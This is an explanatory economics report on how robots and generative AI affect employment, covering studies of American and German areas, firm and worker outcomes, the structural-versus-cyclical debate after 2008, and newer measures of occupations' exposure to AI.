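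Most of this research uses figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers. The federation counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works automatically, can do several manual tasks such as welding, painting or packing, and can be reprogrammed for new ones, which excludes looms and conveyor belts. By this definition, the number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Because there were few robots in 1993, this added only one robot per thousand workers in the United States and 1.6 in western Europe.

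### Robots and jobs in 722 American areas

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. Nobody had recorded how many robots each area had, so they inferred its exposure from its industries:

$$\text{exposure}_c=\sum_i \ell_{ci}\,r_i$$

Here ℓ<sub>ci</sub> is the share of workers in area c who work in industry i, and r<sub>i</sub> is roughly the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers. If carmakers employ a tenth of an area's workers and add 20 robots per thousand, and no other local industry adds any, the area's exposure rises by two robots per thousand workers.

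American firms might buy robots because of other problems, such as bad labour relations, that would have reduced employment anyway. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of these problems, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. If European carmakers also install welding robots, the likely reason is that the robots have improved, not that a plant in Michigan has a labour dispute. They also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

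This approach would fail if something else had hurt the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic. Chinese imports could have done so, but the industries that adopted robots were mostly not those facing the most Chinese competition, and accounting for imports barely changed the results. Employment in the exposed areas had also not been falling relative to other areas between 1970 and 1990.

From 1990 to 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people. The other losses come from reduced local spending. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the fall in employment, and much of the rest was in construction,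 retail and personal services.

The study's weak point is its dependence on the car industry, whose share of local employment explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between areas. Anything else that hurt car towns in these years could therefore look like an effect of robots. To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated separate employment losses of 0.46 points for car robots and 0.37 points for other robots, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The estimated loss was larger when they left out the ten most exposed areas, including Detroit. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that robots reduced employment. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate is about 30 percent smaller without an adjustment for textiles, paper and printing, which were shrinking for reasons unrelated to robots.

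### Why a local loss need not be a national one

A comparison between areas measures only the difference between them. For example, suppose robots eliminate 3,000 jobs in a town that makes cars, but also make cars cheaper. If people in another town of equal size spend the money they save locally, and this creates 3,000 jobs there, the comparison shows the car town losing 6,000 jobs relative to the other town, although total employment hasn't changed.

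The comparison can also understate job losses if the robots let the car town take business from a factory in the second town, because both towns then lose jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national effect with a model of trade between areas, which accounts for cheaper goods and for profits that go to robot owners elsewhere in the country. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This comes to 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 in all. They advise more caution with these figures than with the local ones, because the national figures depend on assumptions such as robots cutting costs by 30 percent.

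Even the local estimates are much smaller than the 47 percent of jobs that Frey and Osborne put at high risk. The national loss was roughly 0.3 percent of US jobs, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment two and a half times as much as robots did. But the United States still had few robots, and at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the total loss would be large if there were many more of them.

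### German factories and services

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. The average district gained an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers, which makes Germany a harder test of the view that the economy reabsorbs workers. The table compares the effect of one additional robot in the two countries.

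| Estimate | Jobs gained or lost per robot |
|---|---|
| United States, local, 1990–2007 | −6 |
| United States, local, 1990–2014 | −4 |
| United States, national, 1990–2007 | −3.3 |
| Germany, local, manufacturing | −1.7 |
| Germany, local, other sectors | +2.0 |
| Germany, local, total | +0.3 |

The estimated effect of robots on total employment in Germany is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of about two and a half, which rules out local losses as large as those estimated for the United States but not smaller ones.

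The evidence that service jobs made up for lost manufacturing jobs is weaker than it appears from the table. Districts with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so the 402 districts provide less information than 402 independent cases would. When Dauth and colleagues allow for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

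Nearly all the gain was in business services, which include cleaning, security and information technology. Some of these jobs may not be new. If a car plant transfers its cleaners to a contractor, the statistics show manufacturing jobs lost and service jobs gained, even though the same people are doing the same work. Dauth and colleagues note that automation may have encouraged this kind of outsourcing. If it did, robots displaced fewer people than the manufacturing figures imply, and services reabsorbed fewer than the service figures imply.

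Surprisingly, factory workers in exposed districts were more likely to stay at their original plant. Three quarters of the additional people who stayed moved to a different occupation there, usually one with less routine work and higher pay. Plants adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people. More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from people who had not yet started work in 1994, and more of them began their careers in services. Young people in exposed districts also became more likely to get a degree and less likely to do an apprenticeship.

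Much of the adjustment in Germany came from newcomers going elsewhere because factory jobs were closed to them, rather than from displaced workers finding new jobs. This is much less painful than a layoff at fifty, but it also means that the German figures are little evidence of whether someone who loses a factory job can find another.

### Seventeen countries together

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had earlier compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour worked and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. According to their summary in IZA's *Robots at work*, an earlier version of the study also found that wages rose, while low-skilled workers lost hours and middle-skilled workers lost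 some too.

These results support the argument that automation makes goods cheaper and so protects jobs. But comparisons between industries leave out the effects of robots outside the industry that uses them. If a robotised factory lays off workers who then spend less at local shops, the resulting retail job losses don't appear in the figures for the factory's industry. In the American study, such indirect losses made up much of the total.

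### Why Germany did better

Job protection is one likely reason. German works councils, which represent employees within a firm, can negotiate to prevent mass layoffs, and dismissing people is expensive. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany. In districts with above-median union membership, manufacturing employment fell by 0.26 percent for each additional robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.75 percent in the other districts. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the gap is real, but a smaller decline in more unionized districts is what one would expect if job protection prevented dismissals. Job protection would also have supported local spending by keeping people employed.

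It doesn't explain why other sectors grew, but exports may. A carmaker that cuts its costs can sell more cars abroad, and then needs more engineers, software and security guards at home. Dauth and colleagues find that the gains outside manufacturing came from robots in car factories, not in other industries. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* similarly argues that countries with strong national innovation systems use robots to raise productivity and exports, which may even increase hours of work, while countries with weaker systems replace more labour.

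If exports are the main reason, not every country can copy Germany. Some of the extra cars it sold would have replaced cars made elsewhere, and the resulting job losses would appear in another country's statistics.

Some of the difference also arises because the German study ends in 2014 and the main American estimate in 2007. Extending the American data to 2014 reduces the local loss from about six jobs per robot to four. That is still far from the German result, and nobody has worked out how much of the remaining gap is due to institutions and how much to exports.

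### Firms that grow when they automate

Studies of individual firms often seem to contradict the American results. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) reviews this research and reports that firms that adopt automation generally increase employment and sales faster than firms that don't. Dauth and colleagues cite a study that found Spanish manufacturers created jobs after investing in robots.

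An adopter can grow while its industry shrinks. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers who make ten units apiece, so the industry sells 2,000 units. One firm buys robots that raise its output per worker to 15, and it cuts its price:

| | Units sold before | Workers before | Units sold after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,650 | 110 |
| Rival without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 550 | 55 |
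| Industry | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 | 165 |

The firm that adopted robots hired ten people and its rival, which didn't automate, cut 45, so the industry lost 35 jobs. A study that compared the two firms would still find that robots were good for employment. Customers bought only 10 percent more when the price fell, and the adopter took most of its extra sales from its rival. If demand had been more elastic, both firms might have kept their workers.

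Adopters may also have been growing anyway, since a firm with many orders has more reason to buy machines. *Firm-Level Automation*, a companion paper by Bessen and colleagues, supports this explanation. Dutch firms that automated grew faster than other firms, but their job growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Bessen and colleagues also cite Bonfiglioli and co-authors (2020), who found that employment fell at adopting firms once they used methods designed to isolate the effect of the robots.

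### What happened to the workers

A firm's headcount can rise while some of its former workers are looking for jobs. To track individual workers, Bessen and colleagues linked Dutch tax and benefit records to a survey of firms' spending on automation services from outside suppliers. This spending covers far more than factory robots, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms with about five million workers a year from 2000 to 2016.

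Automation spending tends to come in bursts. Bessen and colleagues counted a year as a burst if automation's share of a firm's costs was at least three times its usual level, and 29 percent of the firms had at least one. They used the timing of these bursts to estimate how automation affected people who had already worked at the firm for at least three years.

These workers became more likely to leave. The final version of the study (2025) puts their average loss at 9 percent of one year's earnings over five years, with larger losses for older workers, middle-educated workers and those at small firms. Spending on computers had no such effect. The loss came from days without work, and the 2020 version found no evidence that people earned less per day once they were working. Benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

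The loss of 9 percent of a year's pay, about a month's wages, is an average over everyone at the firm, including people who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the entire loss, each would have lost 90 percent of a year's earnings.

Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to fare badly, and their earnings losses can be large, according to a 1993 study by Jacobson and co-authors that Dauth and colleagues cite. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study by Bessen and colleagues, concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do and that its effects are more gradual. Estimates from plant closures are therefore a poor guide to the total losses from automation, although they may still describe what happens to a long-serving worker who is dismissed.

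Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 people who worked in German manufacturing in 1994, comparing workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption with workers in one at the 25th. Over the next twenty years, the more exposed group spent 171 more days at their original plant. They earned less in total, by 8.7 percent of one year's pay, but this difference could easily be chance. Machine operators lost more, about 41 percent of a year's pay over the two decades, while managers and engineers may have gained slightly.

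Dauth and colleagues also conclude that workers who had to leave their plant suffered significant losses. That is plausible, but their figures show only that exposed workers earned less in total from other employers. This would happen even at unchanged pay if more of them stayed where they were.

### Time out of work and early retirement

None of these studies reports how long a typical displaced worker took to find another job. The average loss in the Dutch figures, 9 percent of a year's pay, could mean that one worker in eleven was out of work for a year, which would be a painful but temporary disruption. It could also mean that one in 55 did not work again in the five years, which would be lasting unemployment or retirement for a small group.

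The American evidence covers a longer period, but it tracks local areas rather than individual workers. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their data from 2007 to 2014, each robot's negative effect on local employment is about 40 percent smaller and its negative effect on wages about 40 percent larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting downward and that some of the lost jobs came back as a result. This would fit the view that people can return to work if they accept low enough pay. However, the later years include the financial crisis, and the people working in 2014 may not be the ones who lost their jobs in the 1990s.

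Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about three quarters of the additional people without work in exposed areas had left the labour force and a quarter were unemployed. More people in these areas also drew retirement and disability benefits. On this estimate, only about 0.1 points of the 0.39-point fall in the local employment-to-population ratio would appear as unemployment, so even a lasting loss of jobs could leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged.

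Early retirement was also common in Europe. Older Dutch workers were more likely to retire early after their firm automated. In Germany, where the earlier study had found few people displaced, Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) find in *Training or Retiring?* that robots increased early retirement among manufacturing workers. They counted people as early retirees if they were aged 50 or over, left a job before the official retirement age, and never reappeared in the records as employed or unemployed. Most of those who retired because of robots went straight from work into retirement, whereas workers exposed to import competition more often claimed unemployment benefits first.

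The same study finds that robots also led to more job training, including courses lasting a month or more. But the increase was mostly in services, not in the factories that had installed the robots.

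## Whether unemployment after 2008 was structural or cyclical

When Frey and Osborne published their estimate in September 2013, US unemployment was still above 7 percent, more than four years after the recession had ended. It fell to 3.5 percent by the end of 2019, although many people in 2013 believed that much of it would remain however far spending recovered. The recovery still took about ten years, and a smaller share of adults had jobs at the end than before the crisis.

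### The fear of a "new normal"

Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued that unemployment was largely structural in an August 2010 speech, which the bank published as *Inside the FOMC*. The job openings rate had risen by about 20 percent in a year, but unemployment had also risen slightly. Before 2008, that many openings would have meant unemployment of about 6.5 percent, but it was 9.5 percent. Kocherlakota attributed the difference to a mismatch between workers and jobs, and thought lower interest rates could do little about it.

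He concluded that mismatch caused most of the existing unemployment, but his own figures don't support this. The unexplained three percentage points were about a third of total unemployment, though they were most of the rise since the early 2000s.

People were also staying out of work for longer. In the second quarter of 2010, 45.1 percent of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, compared with a previous peak of 26 percent in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Middle-wage routine jobs in factories and offices had disappeared in the recession and were not coming back. Some observers expected "a new normal" of high unemployment for years to come, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Increase in Unemployment Since 2007*.

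### The search for mismatch

In the best-known reply, *The United States Labor Market* (2012), Edward Lazear of Stanford University and James Spletzer of the US Census Bureau point out that unemployment rose from 4.4 to 10 percent in little over two years, faster than the structure of an economy usually changes. Economists had also talked of a permanently higher rate in the early 1980s, when unemployment peaked at 10.8 percent, but it later fell below 4 percent.

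Lazear and Spletzer then split the rise into two parts. If s<sub>i</sub> is industry i's share of the labour force and u<sub>i</sub> is its unemployment rate, the change in the national rate is

$$\Delta u=\sum_i \bar u_i\,\Delta s_i+\sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta u_i$$

where the bars denote averages over the period. The first sum captures shifts between industries and the second captures higher unemployment within them. Almost the entire rise was within industries. Construction accounted for 19 percent of it, but also for 22 percent of the modest fall between October 2009 and March 2012.

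This is good evidence against the idea that the economy had moved away from the industries people were trained for. It is much weaker evidence against automation as a cause, because software that lets every industry employ fewer clerks would also raise unemployment within industries.

To measure mismatch directly, Lazear and Spletzer compared each industry's share of the unemployed, U<sub>i</sub>/U, with its share of vacancies, V<sub>i</sub>/V:

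$$M=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left|\frac{U_i}{U}-\frac{V_i}{V}\right|$$

M is the share of the unemployed who would have to change industry to make the number of jobseekers per vacancy the same everywhere. Suppose 60 builders and 40 health workers are unemployed, and there are 4 vacancies in construction and 16 in health care. Then 40 builders would have to retrain for health care, so M is 0.4. Even after they retrained, 100 people would still be looking for 20 jobs.

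The US index rose from 0.14 in January 2007 to 0.32 in April 2009. By late 2011 it had returned to its pre-recession level, but unemployment was still almost twice as high as before the recession. Even education and health services, the usual example of a sector short of staff, had about two experienced jobseekers for every vacancy at that time.

Lazear and Spletzer used only twelve industry categories and nine occupation categories, which could hide a lot of mismatch. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, used online job advertisements to study much narrower occupations and individual counties. They calculated how many more people would have been hired if jobseekers could move freely to the best sector, and how much that would have lowered unemployment. Since moving is harder than this assumes, they regard the results as upper bounds for the sectors they studied.

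Other economists started from the Beveridge curve. Diamond describes how Gadi Barlevy estimated the amount by which the curve's outward shift would raise unemployment once the economy returned to full employment. In the IMF working paper *Has the Great Recession Raised U.S. Structural Unemployment?*, Estevão and Tsounta (2011) attributed part of the rise in unemployment to skill mismatches made worse by a weak housing market.

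| Estimate | Points of unemployment attributed to mismatch or structural causes | Total rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kocherlakota, mid-2010 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Barlevy, upper bound, end of 2010 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Estevão and Tsounta, 2010 | about 1.75 | about 5 |
| Şahin and colleagues, narrow occupations, October 2009 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Şahin and colleagues, industries, October 2009 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| Şahin and colleagues, counties | about 0.1 | 5.4 |

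Apart from Kocherlakota's, these estimates attribute less than half of the rise in unemployment to structural causes. Mismatch explained 24 percent of the rise for college graduates and 12 percent for people who had not finished high school. This fits poorly with the view that people were unemployed mainly because they lacked education.

ITIF's *No Structural Change in the Economy* (2012) objected that economists using mainstream theory can't recognize structural change at all. This objection is unfair to Lazear and Spletzer, who looked for structural change in several ways. They also accepted that unemployment could be structural without any mismatch, if every industry permanently needed fewer workers. Between 2000 and 2007, US output rose by about 18 percent while hours worked grew by only 0.5 percent a year. They thought it too early to tell whether this change would last, which only the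 recovery could show.

### Ten years of recovery

Edwards and Smith (2020), in *Job market remains tight in 2019*, give the official figures for people aged 16 and over:

| Fourth quarter | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.8 percent | 66.0 percent | 62.8 percent |
| 2009 | 9.9 percent | 64.9 percent | 58.4 percent |
| 2013 | 7.0 percent | 62.9 percent | 58.5 percent |
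| 2019 | 3.5 percent | 63.2 percent | 61.0 percent |

Evidence from 2009 to 2013 gave some support to the view that unemployment was structural. The unemployment rate fell by almost three percentage points, but the share of adults with a job hardly changed. After 2013 that share rose by 2.5 points even though the population was ageing, and unemployment fell to its lowest level since 1969.

Low inflation is further evidence that the unemployment was cyclical. If most of the unemployed had been unsuited to the available jobs, extra spending should have pushed up wages and prices long before unemployment fell to 5 percent. Instead, inflation fell below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in early 2012 and was still below it in 2016. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, Kocherlakota (2016) wrote that his concerns about mismatch had been "largely misplaced". He had changed his mind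 by September 2012, partly because of the research that Lazear had summarized. His 2010 forecast that unemployment would stay above 8 percent into 2012 was correct, but a long slump would also have kept it that high.

Unemployment in the euro area took a similar path, with a second recession in the middle. By Eurostat's count, it rose from a little over 7 percent in early 2008 to about 12 percent in 2013, then fell back to around 7.5 percent by late 2019. The differences between countries are hard to explain by technology. In Spain, where a housing boom had collapsed, unemployment went from about 8 percent in 2007 to 26 percent in 2013. In Germany, which used far more robots, unemployment fell to about 3 percent by 2019. Spain's rate was still 14 percent in 2019, but Spain also had very high unemployment in the 1980s and 1990s, which economists usually blame on its labour market rules.

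### Routine jobs that disappear in recessions

Unemployment fell, but the same jobs didn't necessarily come back. Since the 1980s, employment in many rich countries has shifted from middle-paid occupations towards high-paid and low-paid ones, which economists call job polarization. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012) that this happens in bursts, with 92 percent of the decline in US routine jobs since the mid-1980s taking place within twelve months of a recession. Routine jobs returned after the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, but not after those of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, when total employment was also slow to recover.

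A firm may put off reorganizing its accounts department until a slump, when retraining and dismissing staff disrupts less work. It might then let three of its ten clerks go and, when orders return, buy software instead of hiring replacements. The clerks' unemployment looks cyclical because it began in a recession, but their jobs are permanently gone.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found support for this in US job advertisements. Their 2018 paper *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* reports that employers in cities hit harder by the recession raised their skill requirements more, and still had higher requirements years later. The same employers tended to invest more in equipment. Şahin and colleagues likewise attribute at least half of the rise in mismatch between broad occupations to the split between routine and non-routine work, mostly because of routine manual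 jobs.

There are good reasons to doubt that technology explains the timing, however. Many routine manual jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in every recession. Bricklayers who lost their jobs in 2008 lost them because of the housing crash, not automation. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan showed in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015) that middle-skill jobs have long been more cyclical than others, partly because of the industries they are in.

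The international evidence is a bigger problem for Jaimovich and Siu. If technology caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because they use the same technology and have also lost middle-wage jobs. Graetz and Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), using data on 71 recessions. Outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, and industries with more routine work did no worse than the rest. If technology contributed to America's jobless recoveries, it must have combined with something particular to America.

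Even if Jaimovich and Siu are right, their finding concerns which jobs exist, not how many people are permanently out of work. The clerks' jobs did not return, but by 2019 the unemployment rate was lower than before the recession. Their finding does change how to read the early years of a slump, because a technological shock can look like an ordinary recession while it is happening. Waiting for the recovery to tell the two apart means missing the period when displaced workers most need help.

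### How a slump can cause lasting unemployment

Cyclical unemployment can also be mistaken for structural, because a slump can leave people out of work for years without any change in technology. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986), Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers called this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. Unemployment in western Europe had risen from 2 or 3 percent in the 1960s to around 10 percent and showed no sign of falling.

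Their main explanation was that people with jobs bargain over wages and people without jobs don't. Suppose 100 workers at a firm negotiate a wage at which they expect the firm to employ all of them. Demand turns out lower than expected, and the firm dismisses ten. The next year, the remaining 90 negotiate the highest wage that keeps 90 people employed, and the ten stay out. Employment n then follows

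$$n_t=n_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where ε<sub>t</sub> is the surprise in demand that year. Nothing in the equation pulls employment back to 100. Only a favourable surprise can do that.

Long unemployment can also make people harder to employ. They get out of practice, and employers may take the gap in their record as a bad sign. Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent out about 12,000 fictitious job applications in American cities and found that employers called applicants back less often the longer the applicants had been unemployed, with most of the decline in the first eight months.

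Automation was a poor explanation for Europe's unemployment in the 1980s, though a popular one at the time. A wave of labour-saving machines should have sped up productivity growth, but that growth had slowed sharply in the 1970s. American firms had access to the same machines, yet US unemployment fell in the 1980s. Economists also looked for mismatch between job seekers and vacancies, but a 1991 collection of country studies edited by Fiorella Padoa-Schioppa, which Şahin and colleagues cite, concluded that it was not an important cause.

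Most economists came to accept an explanation that combines shocks with institutions, which Blanchard and Justin Wolfers set out in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment* (2000). All the rich countries suffered slower productivity growth and then higher real interest rates, but unemployment rose more and lasted longer in countries that paid benefits for longer or made dismissals more expensive. The third shock was a fall in demand for labour at given wages. This could partly reflect technology that favoured capital, so automation could be a secondary cause in their account.

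In the United States after 2008, hysteresis mostly took the form of people leaving the labour force. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019), Danny Yagan used tax records to follow workers of similar age and earnings who had worked in the same industry but in places the recession hit differently. For each extra percentage point of local unemployment in 2007–09, workers were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. Scaled up to the whole country, this would explain more than half of the age-adjusted fall in employment since 2007. Scaling up is as risky here as it was for robots, but the comparison is useful because similar workers in the same industry presumably faced much the same technology.

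### Men who stopped looking for work

An unemployment rate of 3.5 percent could leave out many people who had lost work to technology and given up looking. Ageing explains part of the low participation in 2019, and the part it does not explain had been shrinking. Lazear and Spletzer cite a 2012 forecast that participation would fall by another 2.7 points by 2020, two thirds of it because of ageing. In Edwards and Smith's figures, it fell by only 0.9 points between the end of 2011 and the end of 2019. The employed share of people aged 25 to 54 was back at its 2007 level of about 80 percent.

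Men of that age are the real exception, and their withdrawal began long before the crisis. The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported in 2016 that their participation had fallen from 98 percent in 1954 to 88 percent. It recovered by only about a point by 2019. The fall was steepest among men without a college education. Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Trade and technology.** Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the evidence on falling US employment between 1999 and 2018, for both sexes, and ranked Chinese imports and industrial robots as the most important causes apart from ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate for robots up to 2007 was only 0.2 points of the employment-to-population ratio, but it leaves out software.
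- **Disability benefits.** The Council estimated that these explain at most half a point of a fall of about eight points since 1967. If generous benefits had drawn men out of work, employers should also have had to pay more to attract the others, yet the relative wages of less educated men fell.
- **Health.** Alan Krueger found in 2017 that on a typical day nearly half of the men aged 25 to 54 who were outside the labour force took pain medication. He estimated that the growth in opioid prescriptions could account for a fifth or more of the fall in men's participation since 1999. Abraham and Kearney thought the evidence on drugs was too preliminary for a firm number.

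These shares can't be added up, because one cause can lead to another. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Mariel Schwartz found that opioid use and deaths rose more in places that lost more manufacturing jobs. A man who loses his factory job to a robot, develops back pain and ends up on disability benefits could be counted under all three headings. Technology therefore probably contributed to the decline, especially for men without a degree, but no study has isolated its share. Men's participation fell more in the United States than in most other rich countries, which suggests that much depends on what happens to people after they lose a job.

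### Tests for the next slowdown

Several checks that would have helped in 2010 can also help interpret a later slowdown, such as the fall in hiring since 2022.

Comparing jobseekers with vacancies in each occupation shows whether retraining could help. If even growing occupations have more jobseekers than vacancies, the immediate problem is a lack of jobs. Like the Beveridge curve, this comparison doesn't show whether the cause is a slump or a general loss of demand for labour.

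Productivity data can help show whether automation caused the high unemployment after 2008. If machines were replacing workers across the economy, output should have recovered well before employment, and output per hour should have grown unusually fast for years. US productivity did jump in 2009 and 2010, as firms cut staff faster than output. But from 2007 to 2019 it grew at only about half the rate of the previous seven years, which is hard to reconcile with widespread automation.

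Wages and prices show how much further a recovery can go. If unemployment is structural, both should start to rise quickly while many people are still out of work. From early 2012, inflation below target was a sign that the Federal Reserve had room for more stimulus.

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 is a better guide than the unemployment rate to whether displaced workers have found jobs, and the most informative comparison is between its levels at the peaks of two booms. For the 2008 crisis, that comparison wasn't possible until 2019. When an answer is needed sooner, researchers can compare places that use the same technology but had slumps of different depths. If employment stays low only where the slump was deep, the slump is a more likely cause than the technology.

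## How generative AI changed the ranking of jobs at risk

In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected machines to replace most drivers, office clerks and production workers first, and jobs that needed creative or social intelligence to last longest. Generative AI, which spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, has changed this order. It can write, program and hold a conversation, but it can't do physical work such as repairing a motorcycle. Clerks still rank high on most measures, while programmers and writers have moved up and many manual workers have moved down.

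### The 2023 reappraisal

Ten years after their estimate, Frey and Osborne largely conceded in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation for work done on a screen. They had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as low risk, but language models could now write essays and code, and image generators could do some of a designer's work. Chatbots could also handle many exchanges that used to require social intelligence, and Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They wrote that, as a general rule, tasks people can do remotely are now potentially automatable.

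Frey and Osborne conceded less about originality. In their view, generative AI recombines existing ideas and doesn't make conceptual leaps, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. AI does best when there is a clear measure of success, such as the score in a video game, but nobody can specify one for something entirely new. They asked what prompt could have produced Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as a work of art.

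Frey and Osborne expected personal trust to protect a good deal of work that relies on social skills. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicine, and a personal relationship probably helps. Language models also invent facts, which makes them risky for dealing with important customers. Amazon kept human account managers for big brands such as Nestlé and used AI for smaller contracts. According to a summary of the paper by the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, they expected firms would mostly keep a human in the loop.

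Frey and Osborne argued that some mistakes in physical work can't be undone. A fatal crash is irreversible, whereas a student can delete a reference that ChatGPT made up. They therefore expected AI to spread in customer service and warehouses well before driving.

For most creative workers, Frey and Osborne predicted lower pay rather than unemployment. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which made detailed knowledge of city streets much less valuable. When Uber entered a city, it brought in new drivers, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent. Frey and Osborne expected language models to help average writers undercut better ones in a similar way.

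These conclusions rested on a forecast that AI would not improve much without a major breakthrough. Frey and Osborne thought language models might not become much more capable than those of 2023, because developers had already used so much of the available text and might not pay for much more computing power.

### The three bottlenecks in late 2026

That forecast was wrong, and mathematics is the clearest case. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a score of 0.047 because their work includes "developing new principles", though they allowed that computers might eventually replace mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for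 years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

These proofs are hard to describe as remixes of existing work, so originality in itself no longer protects an occupation. But they fit Frey and Osborne's view, in the same reappraisal, that AI needs a clear measure of success, because a proof is either valid or not. Frey and Osborne also noted that invented facts might be fixable where there is a clear test of truth. There is no such test for deciding which questions are worth asking, or for conceptual art.

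Code can also be tested by running it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, a type of work that has traditionally taken experts years.

Work that requires social intelligence has split into more and less exposed tasks, roughly where Frey and Osborne said in 2023 that it would. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, measured actual use and ranked customer service representatives as the second most exposed occupation. It found no sign of people using Claude to authorize drug refills, although Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could in theory speed this up. Trust and regulation in high-stakes work could explain the absence, but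 pharmacies may just use other software.

Perception and manipulation is the bottleneck to automation that has weakened least, although robots have improved too. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Frey and Osborne expected robots to work in structured settings like this one, and a 4 percent failure rate is much more acceptable when handling car parts than when carrying passengers. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

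### How the new measures work

Most newer studies estimate exposure, which is how far AI could perform or assist an occupation's tasks, and make no claim about how many jobs will disappear. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. People and the language model GPT-4 sorted the tasks in O\*NET by whether AI could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality:

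- **E1:** a language model can do this on its own.
- **E2:** it would need additional software built around the model.
- **E0:** neither is enough.

An occupation's main score, β, is then

$$\beta = (\text{share of tasks rated E1}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{share of tasks rated E2})$$

with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, its score is 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed.

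Anthropic's measure adds data on how people use Claude at work. A task counts as covered only if its β is at least 0.5 and people use Claude for it often enough at work. The measure gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. Coverage is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent.

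Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. They matched each conversation to general work activities, such as writing commercial material, and scored occupations by how often people used Copilot for the activities involved in each occupation, how often it completed the request and how much of the activity it could handle. The scores are based on actual use rather than theoretical ratings of exposure, although GPT-4o did the matching.

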